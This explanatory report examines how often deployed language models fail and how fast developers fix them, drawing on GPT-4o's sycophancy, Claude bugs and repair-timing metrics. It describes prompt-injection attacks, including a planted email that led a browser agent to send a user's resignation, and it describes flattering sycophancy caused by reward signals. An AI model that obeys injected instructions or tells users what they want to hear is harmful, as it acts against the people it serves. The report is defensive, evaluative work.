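# Measuring whether deployed AI models fail less often and get fixed faster, and what that shows about second chances

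## The question and its terms

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. A company makes one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts human writing well, and then trains it further to give people useful answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, and the models increasingly also act on a user's behalf, for instance by writing and running code. In use, the models sometimes invent facts, give help that their developers forbid, or encourage a user in a bad plan. Developers learn of some of these failures and make changes in response.

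Do deployed language models fail less often than they used to, and do their developers fix the failures faster?

The answers matter to a larger dispute about how many attempts humanity gets at building very capable AI safely. A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. A retry is another attempt after a failure, made with what the failure taught. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be a critical try, and illustrates the idea with the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982 NASA sent the lander a battery software update that overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could receive no more updates. A commenter under the essay summed up the opposing view that there will be a first critical try, but people can learn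 from experiments before it. If the failures of today's models are becoming rarer and shorter, that looks like this kind of learning. This report first examines measurements of whether that is happening, then whether such a trend would suggest that a second chance will be available when it counts.

No agreed public series appears to exist for how long developers take to fix flaws in language models. In software security, the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes reports of security holes to software makers, publishes the date of each report and each release. *SoK* (2026), a study of language models in vulnerability research, used those dates for a sample of 1,417 advisories and found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Nobody can yet do the same calculation for ChatGPT or Claude. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues,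 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers make the reports public or share them with competitors. It puts flaw reporting for AI "decades behind" its counterpart in software. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre says that people instead email the developer privately, and the report vanishes, or post it on social media to shame the company, and that neither route ensures a fix. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls developers' current practice in responding to AI incidents "fragmented and sometimes improvised".

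The nearest published figures come from the security-testing firm Cobalt and cover applications that its customers run. SC Media reported that Cobalt had rated 32% of its findings in language-model systems as high risk, against 13% across all its tests, and that many of the flaws remained open. These figures describe one point in time and don't show how quickly developers repair the models themselves, or whether that is changing. The other evidence is accounts that developers have chosen to publish, usually after something went wrong, and a few of these are detailed enough to date the events they describe.

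### Failure, flaw, incident, exposure

A failure is an output or action of a deployed model that breaks a stated standard, such as the developer's own rules or the law. For example, if the rules forbid giving out private people's home addresses, an answer that gives one out is a failure. A flaw is the underlying tendency that produces such failures. An incident is a recorded failure that caused harm or nearly did, such as when somebody uses the address to harass the person who lives there and a journalist or public database records the case. Exposure is the amount of use in which the failure could have happened. It can be measured in conversations, or in hours of work for models that act on their own.

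These terms are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to many errors. Developers fix flaws, and a single flaw may cause users a million failures or none, depending on what they ask. Incidents are a small and uneven sample of failures, because somebody has to notice and record them. A count of flaws, failures or incidents means little without a measure of exposure. If recorded incidents rise by half in a year in which use doubles, the rate per conversation has fallen by a quarter.

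Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy, which is close to the definition above except that it includes implicit policies. They define an incident more broadly than this report does, as any real-world event that resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, so a violation with no victim would count. The narrower definition keeps incidents separate from failures in general, which matters when calculating ratios.

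### How a model reaches users, changes and disappears

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes roughly how the company prepares a model for release. OpenAI starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then has it write answers that the training process scores. These scores, called reward signals, push the model towards answers that score well. The candidate then goes through automated tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI also updates models after release, and it put out five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launching it in May 2024.

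A model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send it questions over the internet. Programmers' software reaches it through an endpoint, the address where the developer makes the model available to other programs. Whoever controls the servers can therefore change the model for everyone at once, with nothing for users to install, or withdraw it entirely. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended its two newest models for all users because US export controls took effect immediately and the company could not check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that greeted one of the models every minute. It got a reply at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time and an error message at 6:59. Access came back on 1 July.

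Most changes are smaller, and many leave the weights alone. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words, and rewriting it changes the model's behaviour within minutes of going live. In August 2026 Willison reproduced a system prompt passage that tells Claude about the June suspension, because the suspension happened after Claude's training data ended. Settings in the product around the model also affect the answers users get. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. None of these changes affected programmers who used the same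 models through the endpoint.

A model's name therefore doesn't reliably identify what is running. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's 2023 explanation of its model names. Programmers can pin a dated version, such as gpt-4-0314, which OpenAI promises not to change in ways that affect its output, or use the plain name gpt-4, which points to the latest version. More recently, OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026, with a warning that the model behind that name will change regularly. One name can also cover different behaviour at the same time. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, and through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as its own service. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests to the wrong servers and degraded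 the answers. In the worst hour, the bug affected 16% of all requests to Sonnet 4. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and below 0.0004% on Google's, so tests run through Google would have missed the problem.

Developers ordinarily withdraw a model gradually. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out four stages (active, legacy, deprecated and retired), with at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires. Claude Opus 4.1 got its notice on 5 June 2026 and retired on 5 August. Requests to a retired model fail, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies. If nobody measured a model's failure rate while it was available, that rate mostly can't be recovered.

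All this holds for models that stay on their developer's servers. If a developer publishes the weights, each downloaded copy keeps behaving the same way until its owner replaces it. In the same SC Media article, Ollmann, a security specialist, says that firms building on such models depend entirely on the supplier for a repaired version and then have to replace the whole model with it.

### The life of a flaw

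The flaw with the best-documented history is probably GPT-4o's sycophancy in the spring of 2025. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

The flaw began in training, when OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked good on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially thought that together these changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests looked fine, and users in the small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

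OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so exposure was large from the first hour. OpenAI's account dates every stage except the first harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, cites Bloomberg on a user who posed as someone with an eating disorder, asked for encouragement and got it. That was a failure, but it isn't clear that it was an incident, because the user was pretending. Some users were not pretending, but nobody has counted them.

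By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was not acceptable, and by its own account this was when it detected the flaw. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. This was containment, a quick measure that limits the damage while the cause remains. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The flaw lasted about five days from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback, and for three of them OpenAI had not yet recognised it. The three-day figure is debatable, because if the testers' unease counts as knowledge, detection came before release and the delay was in acting on it.

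Going back to the old version of GPT-4o removed everything the update had added, good and bad, and left the model as sycophantic as it had been before. OpenAI described the old version as "more balanced" but never as free of sycophancy. The remaining stage is checking that a fix works and keeps working. For this, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

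Not every flaw surfaces this quickly. Anthropic's misrouting bug started on 5 August 2025 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Users complained early in the month, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. It deployed a fix on 4 September, which was fully in place on its own service and Google's cloud by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September. The flaw lasted 30 days if counted to the first deployment of the fix, or 44 days if counted to the end of the rollout.

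A flaw can return after an attempted fix, or pass from one model to the next. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers worked around a fault in how Claude picks its next word. In August 2025 they shipped what they took to be the proper repair and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug, and the answers got worse again. At OpenAI, a flaw passed between models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. Mentioning goblins breaks no serious rule, so this case is more a stand-in for a failure than an example of one, but the mechanism would be the same for something worse. OpenAI found the source only after GPT-5.4. A reward signal meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers with creatures in them, and the habit had spread to answers without that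 personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal and the examples containing creatures from its training. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had a stronger tendency to mention goblins than GPT-5.4. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, that suppresses the goblins. The instruction stops most of the failures but leaves the flaw in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

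## What counts as a failure and as a fix

OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins counts as a fix if the word then appears no more often than a limit chosen beforehand. The rate has to be measured over many answers, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

### A flaw is a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same request should get the same answer every time.

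In practice, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini gave the equivalent of seven different answers in 30 runs, and llama3.1-8b gave about three. Replacing some of the prompt's words with synonyms raised the figure for gpt-4o-mini to about 17. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new answer. Part of the variation comes from the servers, where rounding errors and the grouping of requests can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Nicholson compared only the wording, so two answers that meant the same thing could count as different. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave seven Claude models 25 programming prompts, three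 to five times each, and checked whether the answers met set requirements. For some prompts, the answer passed every check on one run and failed on another.

A flaw is a probability of failure under stated conditions, including the wording of the request, the system prompt, the temperature, any filters around the model and the number of tries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in text a model reads, such as a web page or an email. On one benchmark, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts. In a separate coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts worked, but at least one worked in 13 of the scenarios, so the failure rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario.

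### Writing a standard that two judges apply alike

If two people can disagree about whether an answer failed, the failure count depends on who judged it. Under a rule that a model must not reveal private information, one judge might fail an answer that names the town where somebody lives, and another might pass it. A usable rule would fail an answer that gives a street and house number as the home of a private individual, unless the user supplied that address earlier in the conversation. A wrong address would also fail, because it can send somebody to a stranger's door. A town or postcode alone would pass. Each conversation would count once, however many addresses it contains.

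Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected failures for an experiment on repairs. They counted an answer as a failure when the request had a clearly harmful purpose and the answer gave practical help with it, and they left out answers that were vague, poor or merely suggestive. Excluding these borderline cases makes it easier to agree on what counts as a failure, but a rate measured this way misses the weaker failures.

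A common shortcut is to compare each answer with an expected one. Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* gives the example of asking how many legs humans have. If the expected answer is "two", the test will record a failure when a newer model gives the better answer that most people have two but some have one or none. A rule about what makes an answer wrong avoids this problem.

To find out whether a rule works, two people can mark the same sample separately and compare their marks. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

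κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Canesse and colleagues had three people mark 202 model responses as refusals or not, and kappa for the three pairs of judges was 0.80, 0.84 and 0.94. The majority verdict matched that of WildGuard, a program that classifies responses, on 187 responses, or 92.6%. Given how often each marked a refusal, chance would have produced about 53% agreement, so kappa was (0.926 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534), or 0.84. If kappa is low, the judges can review the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the rule and mark a fresh sample.

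Testers need programs like WildGuard because there are thousands of answers to judge, but these programs' errors matter more as failures get rarer. WildGuard marked 4 of 124 non-refusals as refusals, an error of about 3%, which hardly affects a comparison between rates of 30% and 80%. But a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of good answers would report about 45 failures in 1,500 answers that contained none. A person has to read every answer that such a judge flags, and also a random sample of those it passes, because it will miss some failures too, just as WildGuard missed 11 of the 78 refusals.

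### Kinds of fix

Developers have six main ways to respond to a flaw, and they differ in speed, in what they leave behind and in cost.

| Response | Speed | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o in 2025 | Any flaw the earlier version had | Users lose the update's improvements |
| Changed system prompt | Minutes to publish, days or weeks with full testing | The tendency in the weights | Unrelated answers may change |
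| Filter on inputs or outputs | Fast if a filter already runs | The tendency, wherever the filter misses it or doesn't run | Harmless requests blocked |
| Retraining | Days or weeks for a partial retrain, months for a new model | Usually a lower rate of the same failure | Money, new faults, more refusals |
| Removed tool or feature | Fast, since the weights stay the same | The tendency, without the means to do that harm | Users lose the feature |
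| Withdrawn model | Minutes | Nothing in that model, but its successors may share the flaw | Users lose everything the model did |

Testing is often the slow part of fixing a model. Murphy and Underwood contrast models with ordinary software, where an engineer can find the faulty code, build a new version without it and expect the fault to disappear. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, its weights, its system prompt and the software that serves it, so it is hard to decide which to undo. They estimate that a new model can cost millions of dollars and take several months. Even changing the system prompt or redoing part of the training can take days or weeks when the developer tests the result systematically.

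Filters can be very effective, but their results vary. Anthropic uses filters it calls probes, which inspect the web pages, files and other material a model fetches and flag anything resembling a planted instruction. According to the Opus 5 system card, probes cut the success rate of attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% when the model was operating a computer through its screen. When Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no filters, 7.6% with the original ones and 1.4% with improved ones, though the model had the same flaw throughout. VentureBeat points out that programmers who use Anthropic's models through the API don't get all the safeguards in its own products, so the 1.4% figure doesn't apply to them.

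Filters that block known bad phrases are weaker still. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He recommends limiting what the system can do and enforcing the limits with ordinary software. While a model reads email from strangers, for example, it shouldn't have access to any tool that a stranger shouldn't use. These limits work however the attacker words the message, but they make the assistant less useful, because the user may have wanted it to act on that email.

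A safety fix typically makes a model refuse more legitimate requests, and a developer that reports only how often the model refuses bad requests will hide this. Anthropic tests Claude Code with 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, running each ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.00%, so Sonnet 5 looks safer by that measure alone. But Sonnet 5 succeeded on only 91.55% of the permitted requests, compared with 99.82% for Opus 5.

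### A test for a fix

A developer can reasonably call a flaw fixed if four things are true:

1. The failure rate is below a bound that the developer stated before testing.
2. The rate stays below that bound on reworded requests and on cases that played no part in making the fix.
3. Other behaviour has not got worse.
4. All of this still holds weeks later and after further updates.

The bound has to be set before the result is known, because otherwise the developer can choose a number that the result meets. It should also depend on how harmful the failure is. Mentioning a goblin in one of 500 answers is harmless, but giving instructions for a weapon in one of 500 requests for them is not.

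Testing on unseen cases matters because a developer can make a model pass any fixed list of cases. Anthropic warns in its system card that tests built from known attacks can create a false sense of security, since a model may resist those attacks and fail against new ones. It therefore also tests with attackers that adjust their methods as they go.

Checking other behaviour is the hardest part, because nobody can list everything a model does. Chishti and colleagues recommend separate limits for each kind of task. In their example, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, every file in a given data format must be valid, and no code may break a security rule. An average over all tasks could improve while one of these got worse. Many developers also release a change to a small share of users first and watch for trouble. Murphy and Underwood describe two problems with these trials.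 What a model does depends heavily on what users ask, which changes over time, so a trial may have to run for a long while. Developers also often run several models at once, and these can affect one another, leaving no steady baseline for comparison.

Whether a fix lasts is a matter of repeating the trials later, and comparing a model at two dates brings problems of its own.

### How many clean trials are enough

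Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If there are no failures in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

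To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.2%, a tester needs about 1,500 trials without a failure. If the true rate were 0.2%, a run of 1,500 trials would still have no failures about one time in twenty. A developer that tried twenty inadequate fixes, each leaving a true rate of 0.2%, could therefore expect about one of them to pass.

A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*. With one failure in 1,500 trials, the rate could be as high as 0.32%, and a tester would need roughly 2,400 trials with only one failure to bring the limit back below 0.2%. The number of trials has to be fixed in advance, because the calculation is not valid if the tester starts again after each failure until a run has none.

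Even a failure rate of 0.2% would produce two million failures in a billion requests of the relevant kind. Reducing that to a thousand would require a rate of one in a million, and showing that takes about three million trials without a failure. If a single failure would be a disaster, the rate would have to be far lower than direct testing can show.

Trials are often less independent than they look. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against the model in 129 browser scenarios when it ran with "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario, so if each of the 1,290 attempts counts separately, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.23%. But ten attempts on the same web page have a lot in common. Counting scenarios instead gives an upper bound of 3/129, so the result is compatible with an attacker getting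 through within ten tries in as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Small differences can also be due to chance. The measured rate for Opus 5 operating a computer without extended reasoning rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with probes switched on. That was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic rightly treats it as noise.

The bound covers only the kind of case in the sample. If testers' requests differ from users' requests, 1,500 clean trials show little about how often the model fails in use. OpenAI made a similar point in September 2026, when it revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If the judge misses one failure in seven, as WildGuard did with refusals, the upper bound on the true failure rate rises from 0.2% to about 0.23%.

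### Do targeted fixes generalise?

The most direct evidence comes from Canesse and colleagues, who repaired failures one at a time and then tested requests similar to each one. They put 15,314 harmful requests to eight openly available models and selected each model's 50 clearest failures. They then tried four repair methods on four of the models, all small. Each method is a form of activation steering, which adds values to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request, to make a refusal more likely without changing the model's weights.

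For each failure, a language model wrote 29 similar requests. Nineteen kept the harmful purpose but changed the wording, language, punctuation or spelling. Five copied the structure of the original with a harmless purpose, and five reused its alarming words harmlessly. If the original asked how to make a weapon, one of the harmless requests might ask about the weapon's history. A good fix would make the model refuse the harmful versions and keep answering the harmless ones. The researchers also tested the model on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, before and after the fix.

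The results for the model Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |

All four repairs largely carried over to reworded requests, so they did more than block the exact wording that had failed. But they also made the model refuse many harmless requests. With CAST, the share of similar but harmless requests that the model answered fell by 26 points, while the exam score hardly moved. A developer that checked only the exam would have missed this side effect.

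Some combinations did better. AlphaSteer on the smallest Qwen model refused 92.5% of harmful requests and still answered 94.2% of harmless ones, though the model's exam score fell by almost five points. Others did much worse, such as AST on a small Gemma model, which cut the share of harmless requests answered from 98.8% to 28.4%. The highest refusal rate in the experiment was 95.6%, which leaves 4.4% of harmful requests without a refusal, 22 times a bound of 0.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the repairs, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. Commercial developers also have larger models and can combine retraining with filters. Still, any repair, not just steering, has to trade off catching variants against sparing harmless requests.

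*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small added prefix that cut the rate of toxic text from Llama-3-8B from 85.8% to 23.3% on prompts chosen to be difficult. This is a large improvement, but almost a quarter of the outputs were still toxic. The model's MMLU score barely changed, from 66.0% to 65.9%, though the CAST result shows that a steady exam score can't rule out damage elsewhere. General performance fell more on another model, Aya-23.

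Repairing the cause of a failure may work better than suppressing its effects. *GlitchPatch* (2026) studies glitch tokens, which are pieces of text that a model handles erratically. It tested three models, each on 1,000 harmful prompts containing such tokens. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the prompts before any fix, 6.1% after a repair to how they read the tokens, and 8.8% after a rival method that targeted the unsafe behaviour directly. The token repair had the lowest rate on all three models, but the gap between 6.1% and 8.8% is weak evidence because the automatic judge disagreed with human annotators in 7% of the cases they checked. The drop from 23.4% is much larger than any plausible judging error.

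Repairs to the software around models fail in similar ways. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined security repairs that AI agents wrote for programs containing a language model. Among the failed repairs, between 11.3% and 24.8% closed the security hole but broke the program's normal function. One repair blocked three variants of an attack by cleaning up messages in the main part of the program, but messages in a particular wrapping took an earlier exit that the agent had not changed, so they were never cleaned.

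There is less evidence on whether fixes last, and much of it compares successive versions of a model. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's score for resisting known prompt injections through connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat also notes that Anthropic disclosed a worse result for Claude Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7 in its coding tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few direct attacks in chat succeeded against GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

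Chishti and colleagues saw a possible relapse within a single model. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change on Anthropic's servers, but with only three to five runs per prompt, ordinary sampling variation could explain the result just as well.

### Flaws that developers reduce but do not close

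Prompt injection is the clearest example of a flaw that may never pass a strict version of the test. David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs what is typed into the form. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Training can make it more likely to follow the developer's instructions, but can't guarantee that it will. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be, and that organisations should reduce both the likelihood of a successful attack and the damage it could do.

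OpenAI takes a similar view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes how it defends its web browser, where a model can click, type and send email on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained another model to invent attacks, rewarding it when an attack worked. This attacker could first try an attack in a simulation, read how the browser's model had reasoned, and improve the attack. In one case it planted an email that led the browser's model to send the user's resignation to their chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the browser's model against the new kind of attack and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company expects to keep repeating this cycle and says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

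Browser attacks on Anthropic's models now succeed less often in tests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser product from 23.6% to 11.2%. The later figure of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 came from a different test, so it isn't directly comparable. When Anthropic published that result, it wrote that no browser agent is immune and that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk. The July 2026 system card reports results for several models on a single browser test. With extended reasoning and without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5.

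The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* argues that this flaw is now being fixed, because no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. It adds that this result holds only with auto mode on. Even then, the result is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, and it covers only the attacks that Anthropic's testers devised. Claude Mythos 5 also scored zero with auto mode, although 29.7% of attacks succeeded against it without safeguards. Its zero was therefore due almost entirely to the filters, and the model's underlying tendency to follow injected instructions remained.

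Calling a flaw like prompt injection "fixed" is meaningless without stating a bound and a kind of attacker. OpenAI can give the date it trained the Atlas model against one class of attack, and that class might then count as fixed under all four parts of the test. Prompt injection as a whole remains open, so its time to fix has a start date but no end date.

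## Choosing what to time and what to count

A developer keeps a list of known flaws, some fixed and some open-ended, like prompt injection. To tell whether things are improving, it first has to choose which dates to record and which numbers to calculate from them. There are eight main candidates.

| Metric | Question | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | How long was the flaw live before the developer knew? | Release to detection |
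| Time to contain | How long could the flaw still do harm once the developer knew? | Detection to containment |
| Time to fix | How long did the repair take? | Detection to a live fix |
| Share still open after 90 days | How many flaws does the developer leave unfixed? | Flaws with no live fix after 90 days ÷ flaws detected at least 90 days ago |
| Recurrence rate | Do fixes last? | Flaws that return within a set period ÷ flaws declared fixed |
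| Failures per million uses | How likely is any one use to go wrong? | Failures ÷ exposure × 1,000,000 |
| Rate by severity | Are serious failures becoming rarer too? | Failures per million, separately for each class of harm |
| Share found by the developer first | Does the developer notice flaws before users and researchers do? | Flaws the developer found first ÷ all known flaws |

A dated list of flaws is enough to calculate repair times and recurrence, but failure rates also require a measure of exposure. Repair times and failure rates can move in opposite directions. For example, a developer might fix every flaw within a week and still release models with more flaws each year.

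### One flaw, four durations

Suppose a developer releases a model on day 0, and the model sometimes uses its search tool to find and give out private people's home addresses. The developer learns of this on day 12 and switches off the search tool on day 13. On day 40 it releases a retrained model and turns the tool back on. On day 45 it finishes testing and confirms the failure rate is below the limit it had set. On day 120 an unrelated update brings the flaw back.

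| Start | Stop | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (day 12) | Containment (day 13) | 1 |
| Detection (day 12) | Retrained model live (day 40) | 28 |
| Detection (day 12) | Fix verified (day 45) | 33 |
| Release (day 0) | Fix verified (day 45) | 45 |

All four figures are correct, and a developer that wanted to look quick could truthfully say it dealt with the flaw in a day. The people whose addresses the model gave out would care more about a fifth figure, the 13 days from release to containment. The developer didn't know about the flaw for 12 of those days, so faster engineering would have helped those people very little.

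Containment and repair should be timed separately because engineers under pressure often contain a failure without repairing it. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined four years of service incidents at Microsoft, mostly outages, slow responses and failed deployments, with some bad model output. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of all severe incidents by changing code. They often used something quicker, such as returning to an earlier version. The study's "time to mitigate" is therefore mainly a containment time, and comparing it with another company's time to fix would be a mistake.

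The start date can be hard to establish. Developers can change a model without changing its name, so an outsider often can't tell when a flaw arrived. The developer may not know when it could first have noticed the flaw. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners who responded did not monitor how their models performed in use. The date of detection could be when someone first complained, when an engineer first believed the complaint, or when an investigation formally began. For Anthropic's misrouting bug, those dates were weeks apart.

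The end date is just as much a matter of choice. Boise State University's *Average Time to Resolve Incident* describes a metric that counts the time until the customer confirms that the problem is gone. The university warns that confirmation often takes until at least the next day, which may lengthen its average.

The developer can record the relapse on day 120 as a new flaw or reopen the old entry. If it records a new flaw, its list shows two flaws and the first still has a fix time of 28 days. If it reopens the old entry, the flaw has been around for 120 days and has no working fix. Rootly's *Incident response metrics*, a guide from a company that sells incident software, recommends counting a reopened incident once. That stops relapses from inflating the number of flaws, but it also hides them unless the developer reports a recurrence rate too. The nearest equivalent to a recurrence rate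 in ordinary software is the "rework rate", which Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* (2026) describes as the share of a team's work that goes into unplanned repairs to things it thought were finished.

Measured recurrence also depends on how long the developer keeps looking. This flaw came back 75 days after the developer verified the fix, so a check at 30 days would have missed it. The 90-day metric would have missed it too, because the flaw was still closed on day 102, 90 days after detection.

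### The trouble with "MTTR"

Many organisations report a single figure for all this, called MTTR. The first three letters stand for "mean time to". The R, as Splunk's *What's MTTR?* explains, can mean respond, repair, resolve or recover. Fivenines' *Nobody Actually Measures MTTR the Same Way* sets out the differences:

- Time to respond runs from detection until somebody starts work. For the home-address flaw that is at most a day.
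- Time to repair covers the fix itself, without detection or verification, so it is at most 28 days.
- Time to recover runs from when the service gets worse until it is back to normal. The model had its search tool back and a fix in place on day 40, which makes 40 days.
- Time to resolve sometimes covers everything up to a permanent fix. That could be 45 days, or there could be no figure at all, since the fix turned out not to be permanent.

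Standards bodies don't agree either. Electropedia's *mean time to restoration* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, lists "restoration" as the preferred term and marks "repair" and "recovery" as deprecated. Electropedia's *time to restoration* (2015) starts the clock at the moment of failure, or at detection if nobody knows when the failure happened. That rule would give a developer with poor records a shorter time than one that had traced the same flaw back to its release. Electropedia's *repair time* (2024) includes diagnosis and checking but leaves out administrative and logistic delays. SNIA's *mean time to repair*, from the storage industry's dictionary, defines repair much more broadly and includes the time it takes to notice the failure.

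DORA, a research programme on software delivery, dropped the term in 2023 in favour of "failed deployment recovery time", partly because the old definition mixed failures caused by a software change with those caused by outside events such as a data centre outage. The new name doesn't make clear when to start timing. Apache DevLake's *DORA* starts at deployment. In its example, a change goes live at 10:00, causes an incident at 10:20 and is repaired at 11:00, so the recovery takes 60 minutes, though users have trouble for only 40.

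The simplest solution is to replace "MTTR" with a name that states the two events, such as "median time from detection to live fix". This is longer, but nobody has to guess what it covers.

### Why a mean is a poor summary

The mean in MTTR (mean time to repair) causes problems too. The metric came from manufacturing, where machine parts wear out in fairly predictable ways and an average repair time is informative. Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair Is Not Always A Useful Security Metric* quotes Courtney Nash, who runs a public database of software incidents, saying that MTTR doesn't suit complex software because most incidents are short and a few are very long.

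Suppose a developer has found ten flaws. It fixed eight of them in 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 28 and 60 days, and the other two have been open for more than 90 days. The mean for the eight fixed flaws is about 17 days. If the developer then fixes the last two after 200 and 400 days, the mean rises to 74 days, so finishing the hardest work makes the developer look about four times slower. The median for all ten flaws is 16 days both before and after, because it depends on the fifth and sixth fastest fixes, which took 12 and 20 days, and not on exactly how long the slowest ones take.

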